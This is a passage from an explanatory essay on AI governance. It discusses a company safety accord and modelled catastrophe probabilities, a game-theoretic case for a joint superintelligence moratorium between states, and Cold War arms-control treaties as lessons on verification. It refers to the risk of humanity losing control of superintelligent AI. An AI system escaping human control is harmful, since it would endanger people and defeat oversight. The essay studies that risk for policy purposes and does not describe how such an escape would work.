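The companies use some of the extra safety to go faster. In the second row, they raise the share of computing power they use to make AI more capable from 50 to 75 per cent. This leaves no computing power for serving customers, which is possible only because the model leaves out revenue from customers. Real companies need that income, so they would probably speed up less, and extra safety research would help more than the table suggests. But the accord does not require companies to use 25 per cent of their computing power, or any other share, for safety.

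In this model, even a weak common speed rule, which could delay the end of the takeoff by no more than 12 months, would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 47 per cent. Turning the accord's four layers into law would not have this effect, because each company could still choose its own speed. All these figures depend on the assumption that a full-speed race has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe.

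The accord could make a later agreement on speed easier if the auditors' reports let companies check on each other, but it does not require anyone to publish the results. Lawyers have also warned that regular meetings between competitors may raise antitrust concerns, even though the companies plan to discuss only safety.

### When a moratorium serves a state's interests

A limit on how fast American companies develop AI would not bind Chinese companies. On 2 October, three days after the signing, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down cooperation with China despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping.

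Roussel and colleagues argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a moratorium on superintelligence could still be in both countries' interests. Their model accounts for the size of the lead, the harm from losing control, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how certain the states are that anyone can build superintelligence.

A simplified version shows how two of these matter. Suppose two equally capable states value a safe victory at 1, a safe defeat at 0 and a catastrophe at −C. If both pause until they can build superintelligence safely, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 0.5. A state that races alone has an 85 per cent chance of a safe victory and a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe, so racing alone is worth 0.85 − 0.15 × C. This is less than 0.5 if C is above about 2.3. A state therefore prefers a joint pause if it thinks a catastrophe would be more than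 about 2.3 times as bad as victory would be good.

If the loser would still get 0.3, for example because it could buy the winner's medicines, a joint pause is worth 0.65, and C needs to be only about 1.3. Promising to share the benefits therefore makes a moratorium easier to agree on. In the full model, doubt about whether superintelligence is possible also makes agreement easier, because a state that sprints may gain nothing.

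These thresholds are low, considering that the catastrophe might be human extinction. But in the simplified version, neither state would pause while the other raced, however bad the catastrophe would be. Each also has to believe that the other will pause, and Roussel and colleagues accept that an agreement could be unworkable without ways to verify it.

They argue that governments are becoming more likely to see the danger as serious. In October 2025, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. In a poll, 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. In 2023, about 60 per cent had supported a six-month pause on more powerful AI. Both polls show that caution is popular, but they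 asked different questions, so they don't show that it is growing. Trump's refusal to work with China also suggests that his government weighs the risks differently from voters.

### Two treaties from 1972

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to hold back a technology. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited their defences against nuclear missiles to two sites each, and later to one. It also banned them from developing or testing defences based at sea, in the air or in space. The United States closed its only site in 1976, and the treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

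The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in the same year, banned the development and production of biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments suspected it was doing so, especially after anthrax killed at least 66 people near a military laboratory in 1979, but Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992.

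A major difference between the two agreements was that missile defences were easier to monitor than biological weapons. Missile defence needed huge radars that took years to build, and American satellites spotted an illegal one near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, before it was working. The Soviet government eventually admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. A biological weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine factory, and the convention had no inspectors to tell them apart. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, one side could hide its progress for about twenty years.

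Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not whether its chips are training a more capable AI model or answering customers' questions, so a pause in training would be hard to verify. Missile defence was expensive and did not work very well, so the United States and the Soviet Union gave up little by limiting it. AI companies already have customers willing to pay for each improvement, so they would lose more by pausing and have more reason to cheat.
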